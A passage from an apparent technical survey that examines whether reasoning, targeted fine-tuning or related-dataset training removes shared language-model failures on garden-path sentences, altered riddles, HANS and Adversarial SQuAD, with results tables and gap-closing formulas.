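This also weakens one argument against fine-tuning, which is that if every similar model misses the chef item, their common training lacked something essential. GPT-5's training evidently supplied what it needed for most garden-path sentences, although that training included later stages that taught it to reason.

Reasoning does not help every model. Small ones often got worse:

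| Model | Change in average accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −26 points |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | −18 points |
| DeepSeek 7B | −11 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | +7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | +18 points |
| GPT-5 (low to high effort) | +24 points |

Scores on some sentence types fell even where the average improved. Reasoning lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 27 points on sentences like the deer one and raised it by 23 points on sentences like the chef one. A long chain of reasoning gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake, and the model may also reason its way to the misleading interpretation.

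The results for altered puzzles are similar. All four reasoning models in the main comparison scored about 60% or more, while none of the six others reached 50%. The reasoning models were also newer or stronger in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Malek and colleagues' smaller set of 64 puzzles allows a closer comparison. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% on the altered puzzles, while a version of it that reasons first scored 36%. On the same set, o3 scored slightly higher on the altered puzzles (75%) than on the originals (73%), so the failure had almost disappeared in at least one model by 2025.

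### Did model families improve together?

If shared training causes a failure, the failure should disappear from different model families at about the same time, once developers change what their training had in common. Results on altered puzzles offer some support for this. The four reasoning models in the main comparison came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, which had adopted a similar method and released the models within a few months of one another. All four did much better than the models without reasoning.

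However, simultaneous improvement is weak evidence of a shared cause. Leading models all become more capable over the same months, so they will also start to answer an item that is just difficult at about the same time. Comparing models of similar ability is more informative. Four models without reasoning solved between 75% and 79% of the original puzzles, but their scores on the altered ones ranged from 18% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Famous puzzles must have been common in the training text of all four, yet the alterations misled some models far more often than others.

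The difference between families was even larger in the riddle study. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that an altered riddle had no trick, while each of the other eight models still looked for a trick more than a third of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had among the largest drops in accuracy. Google had therefore largely fixed a problem that persisted in its competitors' models.

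It is not clear what Google changed. Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the models used extended reasoning, but they left nearly all of them at their default settings, and Google's Pro models normally reason by default. Reasoning may therefore have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro should have had the same advantage.

Failures can also return in a company's later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 after GPT-4.1 and o3, but at low effort it scored 47% on garden-path sentences, below GPT-4.1's 59% and o3's 67%. A developer who tested only o3 might have concluded that OpenAI's models no longer misread sentences like the chef one, then seen the problem again in GPT-5 at low effort.

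These differences count against the claim that similar training makes every model miss the same items. They are compatible with the narrower prediction that when a model does miss an item, it will tend to choose the answer that a familiar association suggests. On the altered riddles, the models differed widely in how often they failed, but nine in ten of their errors came from applying a trick. On the genuine riddles, most human errors came from the opposite mistake of taking the question too literally.

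## Does fine-tuning on examples of the failing kind remove the failure?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of the kind a model gets wrong is often enough to raise its score on similar items, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned. In several experiments, it had learned a quirk of the new examples, and most of the failure came back when researchers changed that quirk.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

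Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method for finding out why a model fails a challenge set. They compare it to vaccination, with the challenge examples as the pathogen. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset.
2. Test it on the ordinary test set and on the challenge set, and note the gap between the two scores.
3. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples.
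4. Test it again on both sets, using challenge items it has not seen.

| Outcome | Ordinary score | Challenge score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The ordinary training data lacked variety |
| Nothing changes | Stays high | Stays low | The model cannot handle this kind of item |
| The ordinary score falls | Falls | May or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, for example in how often each answer is right |

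Let O be the ordinary score before step 3, and C₁ and C₂ the challenge scores before and after it. Then

share of the gap closed = (C₂ − C₁) / (O − C₁)

If a model scores 80% on the ordinary test both before and after fine-tuning, and its challenge-set score rises from 50% to 77%, fine-tuning has closed 90% of the gap between the two scores. Comparing only the final scores can mislead, because the gap also shrinks when the ordinary score falls.

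### Results on five stress tests

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five stress tests for natural language inference, which Naik and colleagues built in 2018, mostly by altering items from MNLI.

| Stress test | What it contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | The gap closes |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | The gap closes |
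| Spelling errors | A misspelled word, such as "ordets" | Little changes |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little changes |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs of sentences about quantities | The gap closes, but the ordinary score falls |

Both models tested also failed HANS: ESIM, which is based on an LSTM, and the decomposable attention model, which ignores word order. Both predate pretrained transformers and learned the task only from MNLI, so their results may not carry over to a model with extensive pretraining.

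On word overlap and negation, fine-tuning on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, closed over 90% of ESIM's gap. The decomposable attention model also recovered quickly. These two quite different models shared a failure that very little training could fix, which is evidence against treating a shared failure as a sign that fine-tuning won't work.

However, the negation result is weak evidence that the models understood negation, because every item contained the same added phrase and a model could answer correctly by learning to ignore it.

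Numerical reasoning was an even clearer case. ESIM needed only 100 examples to close the whole gap, and the other model needed 750, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, none of which uses the numbers, give the right answer for 82% of the 7,596 items:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (1,235 correct).
- If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral" (2,532 of 2,664 correct).
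- Otherwise, answer "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first (2,466 of 3,697 correct).

These rules don't hold for ordinary sentences, which would explain why the models got worse on MNLI as they improved on the stress test.

### A closed gap that was a shortcut

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced a reading test called Adversarial SQuAD. The test uses passages and questions from SQuAD, a large dataset based on Wikipedia, but adds a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. For example, one question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer in the passage is John Elway, but the added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

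All 16 models tested did much worse with the distractors. Their average F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For four models examined more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, so different models probably often gave the same wrong answer. People lost only about 3 points on a version with one distractor per question.

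Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the BiDAF model on 400 of these examples. This closed more than 60% of its gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. They suspected that the model was exploiting the position of the distractor, which always came last.

Jia and Liang had already found strong evidence of this. They trained BiDAF from scratch on SQuAD plus a copy of each training example with a distractor added, then tested it on a new set that used different false answers and put the distractor at the start of the passage.

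| Test (F1) | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

By the formula above, training closed 87% of the gap on the familiar kind of distractor and 12% on the new kind. The model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain false answers. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the original data had lacked variety and that the extra examples had repaired the model. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) identifies the same two cues and proposes placing the distractors at random positions during training.

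### Repeating the test on pretrained models

Pretraining can change the outcome even when the challenge examples stay the same. Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, gave BERT, ESIM and the decomposable attention model up to 3,000 examples of each of several kinds of logical inference. They tried many training settings and kept the model M with the highest average of the two scores:

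M* = argmax ½ [S_challenge(M) + S_ordinary(M)]

| Model | Logic items after training | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | −5.9 points |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7% | −6.7 points |

Before this training, versions of all three models had scored between 42% and 47% on the logic items. BERT's score rose to 98%, essentially closing the gap, while the older models improved less and lost more of their earlier performance. The outcome of inoculation therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. The logic items used new names of people and places but the same sentence templates as the training examples, so BERT's score doesn't show that it could reason about differently worded sentences.

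A larger pretrained model did much worse on another task. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, tested RoBERTa-large on statements about tables from Wikipedia. For example, a table that gives an album's release date as 29 March 1979 contradicts the statement that the album came out at the end of that year. The researchers changed the right answers to some items by editing the statement, and to others by editing the table so that it no longer matched the real world.

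Training on 300 such examples raised accuracy from 51.5% to 57.5% on edited statements and from 44.0% to 52.1% on edited tables. In both experiments, accuracy on the ordinary test fell from about 75% to 67%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model relied on artifacts in the original data, which no longer helped on the edited items.

The mix of answers in the new examples may also have contributed to the loss on the ordinary test. Gupta and colleagues did not edit neutral items, which the table neither supports nor contradicts. After training on edited statements, accuracy on the unedited versions of the test items, none of them neutral, fell by less than a point. So most of the loss on the ordinary test probably came from neutral items, because the model had learned to expect that answer less often. Liu and colleagues warn that a skewed mix of answers can have this effect. The skew can't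 fully explain the result with edited tables, where accuracy on non-neutral items fell by about six points.

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) used Adversarial SQuAD to study ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer. They compared randomly chosen training examples with "ambiguous" ones, on which the model's score varied most between passes through the data. To check for the position shortcut, they also shuffled the sentences in each passage.

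| Test (F1) | Before | 700 random examples | 500 ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.3 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Distractor at the end | 71.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Sentences shuffled | 69.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions from other sources) | 49.8 | 48.0 | 46.9 |

After fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, the model scored almost the same on SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD, though nearly 3 points of the narrowing came from a drop in its SQuAD score. The model gained 12.4 points on passages with the distractor at the end, but only 7.0 on shuffled passages. Chen and Tanrikulu take the improvement on shuffled passages as evidence that the model did not depend on the distractor's position, but position probably accounts for a good part of the 12.4-point gain. They also appear to have tested on the full set of 1,787 questions from which they drew the training examples, so the model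 may have remembered some of the answers.

### Does the improvement reach other constructions?

HANS suits this question because researchers can train a model on some of its 30 item types and test it on the others. McCoy and colleagues, who built HANS, added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 1,000 of each type. BERT then scored 100% on HANS. To test whether BERT had only memorized the sentence templates, the researchers repeated the training five times, leaving out a different six types each time.

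BERT scored 97% on items like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", a type it hadn't trained on. It scored 7% on items like "The senators paid in the office danced", which has the same structure as the chef sentence. BERT also learned to associate passive sentences with whichever answer they had in training. When the only passives in its training examples had true conclusions, it accepted every false conclusion from a passive in the test, and when they had false conclusions, it rejected every true one, although it had got all of those right before the extra training.

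Some of the improvement also carried over to a different test, in which sentences compared two people or animals. BERT's accuracy on misleading items rose from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. McCoy and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples and did not copy HANS. They took MNLI sentences such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and swapped subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection," which doesn't follow. They wanted to distinguish two explanations for BERT's failure. Under the "missed connection" hypothesis, BERT already represents sentence structure, but training on MNLI does too little to make it use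 that information, so a few examples of one construction should help with others too. Under the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, pretraining never gave BERT the necessary information, so it would have to learn each construction separately.

The table gives BERT's average accuracy on misleading HANS items by the number of swapped examples added to MNLI.

| Sentence | False conclusion | None | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
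|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 6% | 9% | 41% | 25% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
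| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. The large gain on relative clauses (the second row) supports the missed-connection hypothesis, because the added examples contained only subject-object swaps. Min and colleagues think pretraining may not have given BERT a good enough representation of passives.

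A model can also improve on misleading items just by rejecting more conclusions, true or false, so its accuracy on true conclusions matters too. With 1,215 examples, BERT's accuracy on true conclusions from sentences with relative clauses fell only from 99% to 89%, so its average over true and false conclusions rose from 66% to 86%, a real improvement. For passives, accuracy on true conclusions fell from 100% to 67%, and the average fell from about 50% to 40%. The apparent gain on passives came only from rejecting more conclusions, and BERT had become worse at understanding passives.

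Min and colleagues turned MNLI sentences into passives and added 1,215 of them to the training data, but accuracy on the misleading passives in HANS stayed at 1%. McCoy and colleagues had reached 100% by training on about 2,000 passives, along with examples of all the other types. The two experiments used similar numbers of passives, but McCoy and colleagues generated theirs from the same templates as the test. BERT's pretraining evidently did not prevent it from learning the distinction within those templates, but the 100% may reflect familiarity with the templates more than an understanding of passives.

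### Why do some training examples stay wrong?

A model can also keep failing on examples it was trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this incomplete learning in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models until the training loss stopped improving, then tested them on the same examples, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right option in fewer than 20% of repeated attempts. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

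The multiple-choice format could bias this figure in either direction. A model might choose the wrong option even if it had learned to write the right answer, or guess correctly without having learned anything.

Xue and colleagues then tried to identify the causes, and tested a remedy for each.

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacks background knowledge | 18.7% | More pretraining on relevant text |
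| Later training overwrote earlier examples | 17.4% | Shuffling the data and repeating forgotten examples |
| Too little training | 14.6% | More passes through the data |
| Training examples contradict one another | 14.1% | Removing errors and separating conflicting examples |
| The example contradicts what the model learned in pretraining | 13.2% | More pretraining on verified text |

These causes cover 78% of the unlearned examples. All the remedies raised accuracy, but a remedy for one cause may do little for another. When the model lacked medical knowledge, fine-tuning for ten passes through the data instead of two raised the share of learned examples only from 65.3% to 66.8%, while more pretraining followed by the same fine-tuning raised it to 82.1%. On four text classification tasks, including MNLI, the problem was too little training, and longer training raised one Qwen model's accuracy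 from 88.2% to 90.1%.

Missing facts should matter less for comprehension questions, because the passage supplies the information. But a model with a poor grasp of passive sentences may also lack something that a short round of fine-tuning can't supply. Fine-tuning seems likely to conflict with pretraining on altered riddles, because the model has to unlearn a strong habitual answer.

### When does an unmoved gap point to the model?

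Liu and colleagues interpret a gap that fine-tuning leaves unchanged as a fundamental weakness of the model, but their two cases are weak evidence for this. On length mismatch, ESIM started just 2.5 points below its ordinary score, so there was little to recover. On spelling errors, a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better, which makes it less likely that unfamiliar word forms were the whole problem. But the models were fine-tuned on at most 1,000 examples, which can contain only a small sample of possible misspellings.

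The training procedure could also have limited the improvement. Liu and colleagues stopped training after five passes without progress on the *ordinary* data, even if the model was still improving on the challenge set. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, can matter as much. Gupta and colleagues tried three rates, and training did not converge with two of them. A developer who had tried only those two might have concluded that RoBERTa could learn nothing from the edited items.

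Checking the fine-tuned model's answers on its training examples helps distinguish these explanations. If it still gets them wrong, the cause may be poor optimization, contradictory examples or a real limit of the model, and the easiest fixes to try are new training settings and random seeds. If it gets them right but fails on new items of the same kind, it has probably memorized them, and more varied examples may help. The evidence for a real limit is strong only if the failure persists after both the training changes and the more varied examples.

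## Can fine-tuning on a related dataset close the gap?

When a model fails a test, developers rarely have training examples from the same source. More often they have a dataset for a similar task and must decide whether to fine-tune on it. Fine-tuning on related data often raises scores, and in one case it removed a failure that a whole family of models shared. But most of the gains that researchers have explained came from practice with the format or the task. There is much less evidence that related data helps a model understand sentences it used to misread.

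### What a score gap is made of

A model can miss a target score because it has had too little training on the test's format, such as choosing between lettered options. It may also have had too little training on the task itself, such as answering from the passage when outside knowledge suggests a different answer. The shortfall that remains after enough training on both is the capability gap.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a reading test and the target is 85. Fine-tuning on a related dataset raises its score to 68, while fine-tuning the original model on the test's own training data raises it to 84. The shares of the gap closed are

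related data: (68 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 32%

the test's own data: (84 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 96%

Exposure to the format and the task therefore recovered 24 of the 25 missing points, leaving a capability gap of about 1 point. The related data provided only a third of that gain. A developer who fine-tuned only on the related data might conclude that the model could not learn the task, when it mostly needed examples closer to the test.

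The calculation can mislead if the target is another model's score, because a fair comparison requires giving that model the same training. If the training raises the other model from 85 to 91, the capability gap is 7 points, not 1. The real gap is also larger than it looks if the trained model has learned a quirk of the training set, as BiDAF did when the distracting sentence always came last.

Testing the model with worked examples in the prompt can help separate the effect of learning the format from that of practicing the task. If two examples raise the hypothetical model's score from 60 to 66, about 6 of the 24 points probably came from format, since two examples can teach little else.

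Question format can matter a great deal even when a model knows the answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became available to a model during pretraining and tested each fact in several formats. Once the model could give a fact in one format, the researchers checked whether it could also do so in another by the expected point in training. It could for 72% of facts in multiple-choice questions, but for only 32% in sentence completion. The model could handle ordinary multiple choice by step 99,000 of its training, but a negated version only by step 868,000. A wrong answer in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and the same may be true of reading skills, which the study did not test.

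### From one reading dataset to fifteen others

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested how well training on one reading dataset carries over to others. The study covered over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Most were trained on SQuAD, the Wikipedia-based dataset behind Adversarial SQuAD. The study tested the models on SQuAD and on 15 other question-answering datasets, whose passages came from sources such as news articles, product reviews, film plots, medical articles and school textbooks.

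Most models did much worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD, except for a new set of questions about Wikipedia articles, on which they scored nearly as well. Since new questions alone barely lowered scores, the larger drops must have come from differences in the kind of text or question.

To compare models fairly, Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's average score on the other datasets against its SQuAD score. The fully fine-tuned models lay close to a single line once both scores s were converted to ln(s/(1 − s)), a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%. If β(x) is the average that this line predicts for a model with a SQuAD score of x, then

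effective robustness = (average score on the other datasets) − β(SQuAD score)

For example, if models that score 85 on SQuAD typically average 55 on other datasets, a model that scores 85 on SQuAD and averages 61 on the others has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Awadalla and colleagues fully fine-tuned encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders on SQuAD in the same way, by adding an output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. All three types followed the same line, so a model's SQuAD score was a good guide to its average score on other datasets. Model size was not strongly related to effective robustness in BERT or GPT-2. Updating only a small share of the parameters did not noticeably improve effective robustness, and neither did two training methods designed to make models more robust.

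Two groups of models did better on the other datasets than this line predicts. One group answered zero-shot, receiving only the passage and the question. The other used in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples but the model's parameters stay the same.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning on SQuAD also teaches a model things that help only on SQuAD, such as which phrases its annotators tended to choose as answers. A zero-shot model hasn't learned these, so it has no special advantage on SQuAD over the other tests. The results for GPT models fit this explanation. As the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. Fine-tuning also preserved more effective robustness when the model kept generating its answers as text than when it used the added output layer.

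A model can, however, have high effective robustness without a high score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. A developer targeting one of those other datasets would have gained no advantage from full fine-tuning on SQuAD over putting a few examples in the prompt of the best in-context model.

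The benefit also depended on the target dataset. On DROP, which requires reasoning such as counting or arithmetic about a passage, scores rose quickly once models passed about 70 on SQuAD. Gains on SQuAD made much less difference on SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with text from search results. Training on one question-answering dataset therefore does not guarantee better results on another.

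The comparison is limited because the architectures were pretrained on different text, SQuAD was the only source of training data, and most models had just one fine-tuning run. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier comparisons of the two methods used models of different sizes, so the apparent advantage of in-context learning may have come from larger models. In the paper's own comparison, which used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, the two generalized about equally well.

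### Which differences vanish after equal training?

A model's lead on a test may only mean that its developer prepared it better for that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, checked this by giving 56 pretrained models the same practice. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had started to describe pretraining practices such as including instruction data. For each test, they fitted

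A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the level of log C at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead after accounting for computing.

Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Both leads almost disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from *other* multiple-choice tests, so that experiment tested fine-tuning on related data.

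To check the explanation, they also fine-tuned one copy of each sufficiently large older model on the task data and left the other copy alone. The fine-tuned copies gained leads much like those of the newer models, and training both copies further removed those leads again.

| Comparison | Test | Difference before equal training | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
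| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without a head start | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without a head start | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

Much of the newer models' lead on multiple-choice tests came from the question format. On ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer and older models differed by about a point or less when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to the text of each answer, without seeing a list of options. When the questions included lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Training all the models on the MMLU practice questions reduced both leads to under 1.5 points.

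The older Pythia models show that this can affect a whole family. Before fine-tuning on related data, they did no better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K, while many Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models did well. Afterward, all three families performed similarly for the same amount of pretraining. Older models had needed roughly as much pretraining as a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to beat guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they needed only about as much as a 410-million-parameter one, less than a twentieth of the original amount.

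Pretraining still mattered after equal fine-tuning. The formula explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, almost entirely through the amount of pretraining compute, since the newer models' lead was close to zero. A model with much less pretraining than its competitor will therefore probably stay behind, however much fine-tuning it gets. These results cover only knowledge and mathematics, though, and a model's average score doesn't show whether it still misreads a particular kind of sentence.

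Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models and 24 tests, which included passage questions (BoolQ) and several tests of natural language inference. They fine-tuned each model separately on each test's own training data, 1,464 combinations in all, and checked how well the tests agreed about which models were better. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

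τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Fine-tuning raised the average τ between two tests from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two tests ranked an average of 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% after. Among the nine language-understanding tests, the average τ rose from 0.54 to 0.75. A single factor, which increased with the amount of pretraining, accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after. Many of the apparent differences in what models were good at therefore came from differences in how well they had been prepared for the tests.

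This resembles the one-skill model from item response theory, and neither can reveal a weakness that all the language models share, because such a weakness lowers every score on a test and leaves the rankings unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six tests because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. That is reasonable in a study of rankings, but it removes some of the cases in which fine-tuning did not help.

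### Practice without a training set

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) introduces a version that needs almost no training data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model is first trained on one question with a known answer. It then answers each test question many times, without the answer key, and is rewarded for answers that match its most common answer to that question.

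They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After every model had received the same additional training, the difference nearly disappeared.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That conclusion would be too strong if the training also improved the original model's reasoning, which it may have. But since the training supplied only one correct answer, most of the ability must already have been latent in the model. Models trained on half of one test did almost equally well on the other half, so the gain did not come only from training on the test questions.

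Versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, were an exception and kept a consistent lead. Training the original model on its own answers evidently couldn't bring it to the same level.

This kind of practice would be a poor way to correct a confident misreading. If a model wrongly answers "yes" in most of its attempts at the chef question, training rewards that answer and makes the error more frequent.

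### Where related training has helped

The simplest form of transfer is to train a model on a large related dataset before training it on the target task. Jason Phang, Thibault Févry and Samuel Bowman tried this in 2018 with models such as BERT, using MNLI and other large datasets for the intermediate training. The intermediate training helped most when the target task had few examples. In 2020, Yada Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested 110 combinations of intermediate and target tasks with RoBERTa and found that intermediate tasks requiring complex inference and reasoning tended to work best. Both experiments also used training data for the target task, so they show that related data can supplement that data but don't show that it can replace it.

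Training aimed at negation has also had some success. In 2021, Arian Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT to assign lower probability to words that would make a negated statement false. Its average error rate on completions like "Birds cannot ___" fell to 4%, but it improved less clearly on inference questions containing negation. In 2025, MohammadHossein Rezaei and Eduardo Blanco further trained BERT and RoBERTa on tasks that included predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Their scores on CondaQA, the test of negation in reading, rose by 1.8% to 9.1%. This is some of the most direct evidence that related training can improve comprehension, because the new task was quite unlike answering questions about a passage. But the gains were modest, and both experiments used small, old models.

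Developers who have no suitable dataset can also generate one. *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice the conditions attached to a claim. For example, one medical paper reports that giving birth two or more times lowered the risk of breast cancer only among women with a BRCA1 mutation, so a model that leaves out the mutation has misread the text. The researchers fine-tuned models on either paragraphs generated from templates or real text, then asked them to extract claims with their conditions. The table shows the share of claims from medical papers that each model recovered in full.

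| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on artificial text | Trained on medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.6% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.6% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.4% | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| FLAN-T5 | – | 5.6% | 34.4% |
| SpanBERT | – | 0.0% | 28.2% |

Qwen gained almost as much from the artificial text as from the medical papers. It started far below Llama, so both datasets may mainly have taught it the answer format. Llama gained nothing from either. For FLAN-T5 and SpanBERT, a small encoder, only the medical papers helped much.

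After training on artificial paragraphs, FLAN-T5 recovered 98% of the claims in new artificial paragraphs but none of those in posts from the discussion site Reddit. After training on other Reddit posts, it recovered 12.7% of the claims in the Reddit posts. A high score on new items from a related dataset therefore doesn't indicate that the model will do well on the target dataset.

### Where the improvement did not carry over

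Training a model to imitate a stronger one can make it seem to have improved more than it has. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style more easily than its abilities. This is consistent with the lasting lead of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, because those models learned from worked solutions to mathematical problems and Wang and Heckel tested them on mathematics. Imitation may close a gap only on tasks that the stronger model's answers cover.

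The reversal curse is an even narrower case of failed transfer. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes experiments that trained models on invented facts about people, some with the name first and others with the description first. Models that learned to give the name from the description could not give the description from the name. More data did not help. The original dataset had 30 facts of each type, each worded 30 ways. After training on a version with 100 facts and 100 wordings, 40,000 documents in all, GPT-3-350M did worse than chance in the reverse direction. Llama-7b also failed with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged.

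Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning more systematically, using invented facts that could not have been in the models' pretraining text. Putting the facts in the prompt generally let models use them more flexibly than fine-tuning on the same facts did, including for reversals and simple deductions. However, fine-tuned models could reverse some facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

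Researchers have not settled why in-context learning and fine-tuning differ. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that in-context learning preserves rich internal representations of the input. Fine-tuning may more readily discard details that the training examples didn't require, which would hurt performance on later questions that depend on them.

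The 2025 comparison also suggests a remedy. The researchers put the training facts in a model's prompt, had it draw inferences from them, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalization. For reading, the same approach might mean adding several questions about each training sentence, such as who did the hiring, who was hired and whether the chef hired anyone. That is only a guess, because the experiments concerned facts learned in training, while a comprehension question comes with its facts in the passage.

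### Do pretraining scores predict the result?

A developer with several pretrained models might fine-tune only the one that already does best on the target test. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, examined how well this works. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text, then fine-tuned them all on the same general instruction data. For each test, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before fine-tuning and the nine after.

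The correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. It was consistently high for science and common sense but below 0.3 at both sizes for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test. For MNLI, it was −0.34 among the smaller models, so the mixtures that scored higher before fine-tuning tended to score lower afterwards. A poor score on a reading test before fine-tuning may therefore be a weak predictor of the score afterwards.

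With only nine mixtures, these correlations are very uncertain. An observed value of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. Small models may also do so poorly on MultiRC that the differences between them are mostly noise.

Zhang and colleagues found a closer relationship with how well a model predicts ordinary text. Among models without instruction tuning, those that predicted text better usually did better after task training too, with an average τ of 0.78. Their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes differences in ability much easier to detect than among models of one size. Text prediction seems a useful guide for choosing between models of very different strength, but it is safer to fine-tune more than one when the models are similar.

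### When other models have already tried the remedy

If several models similar to a developer's own still fail the target test after fine-tuning on related data, that is evidence that the same approach won't work for the developer's model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the earlier attempts had in common.

Say there is an even chance that related data can fix the failure at all. If it can, suppose that any particular dataset has a 50% chance of being suitable, and that a suitable one works for every model. After one failed attempt, the chance that related data can work falls from 50% to

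(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 33%

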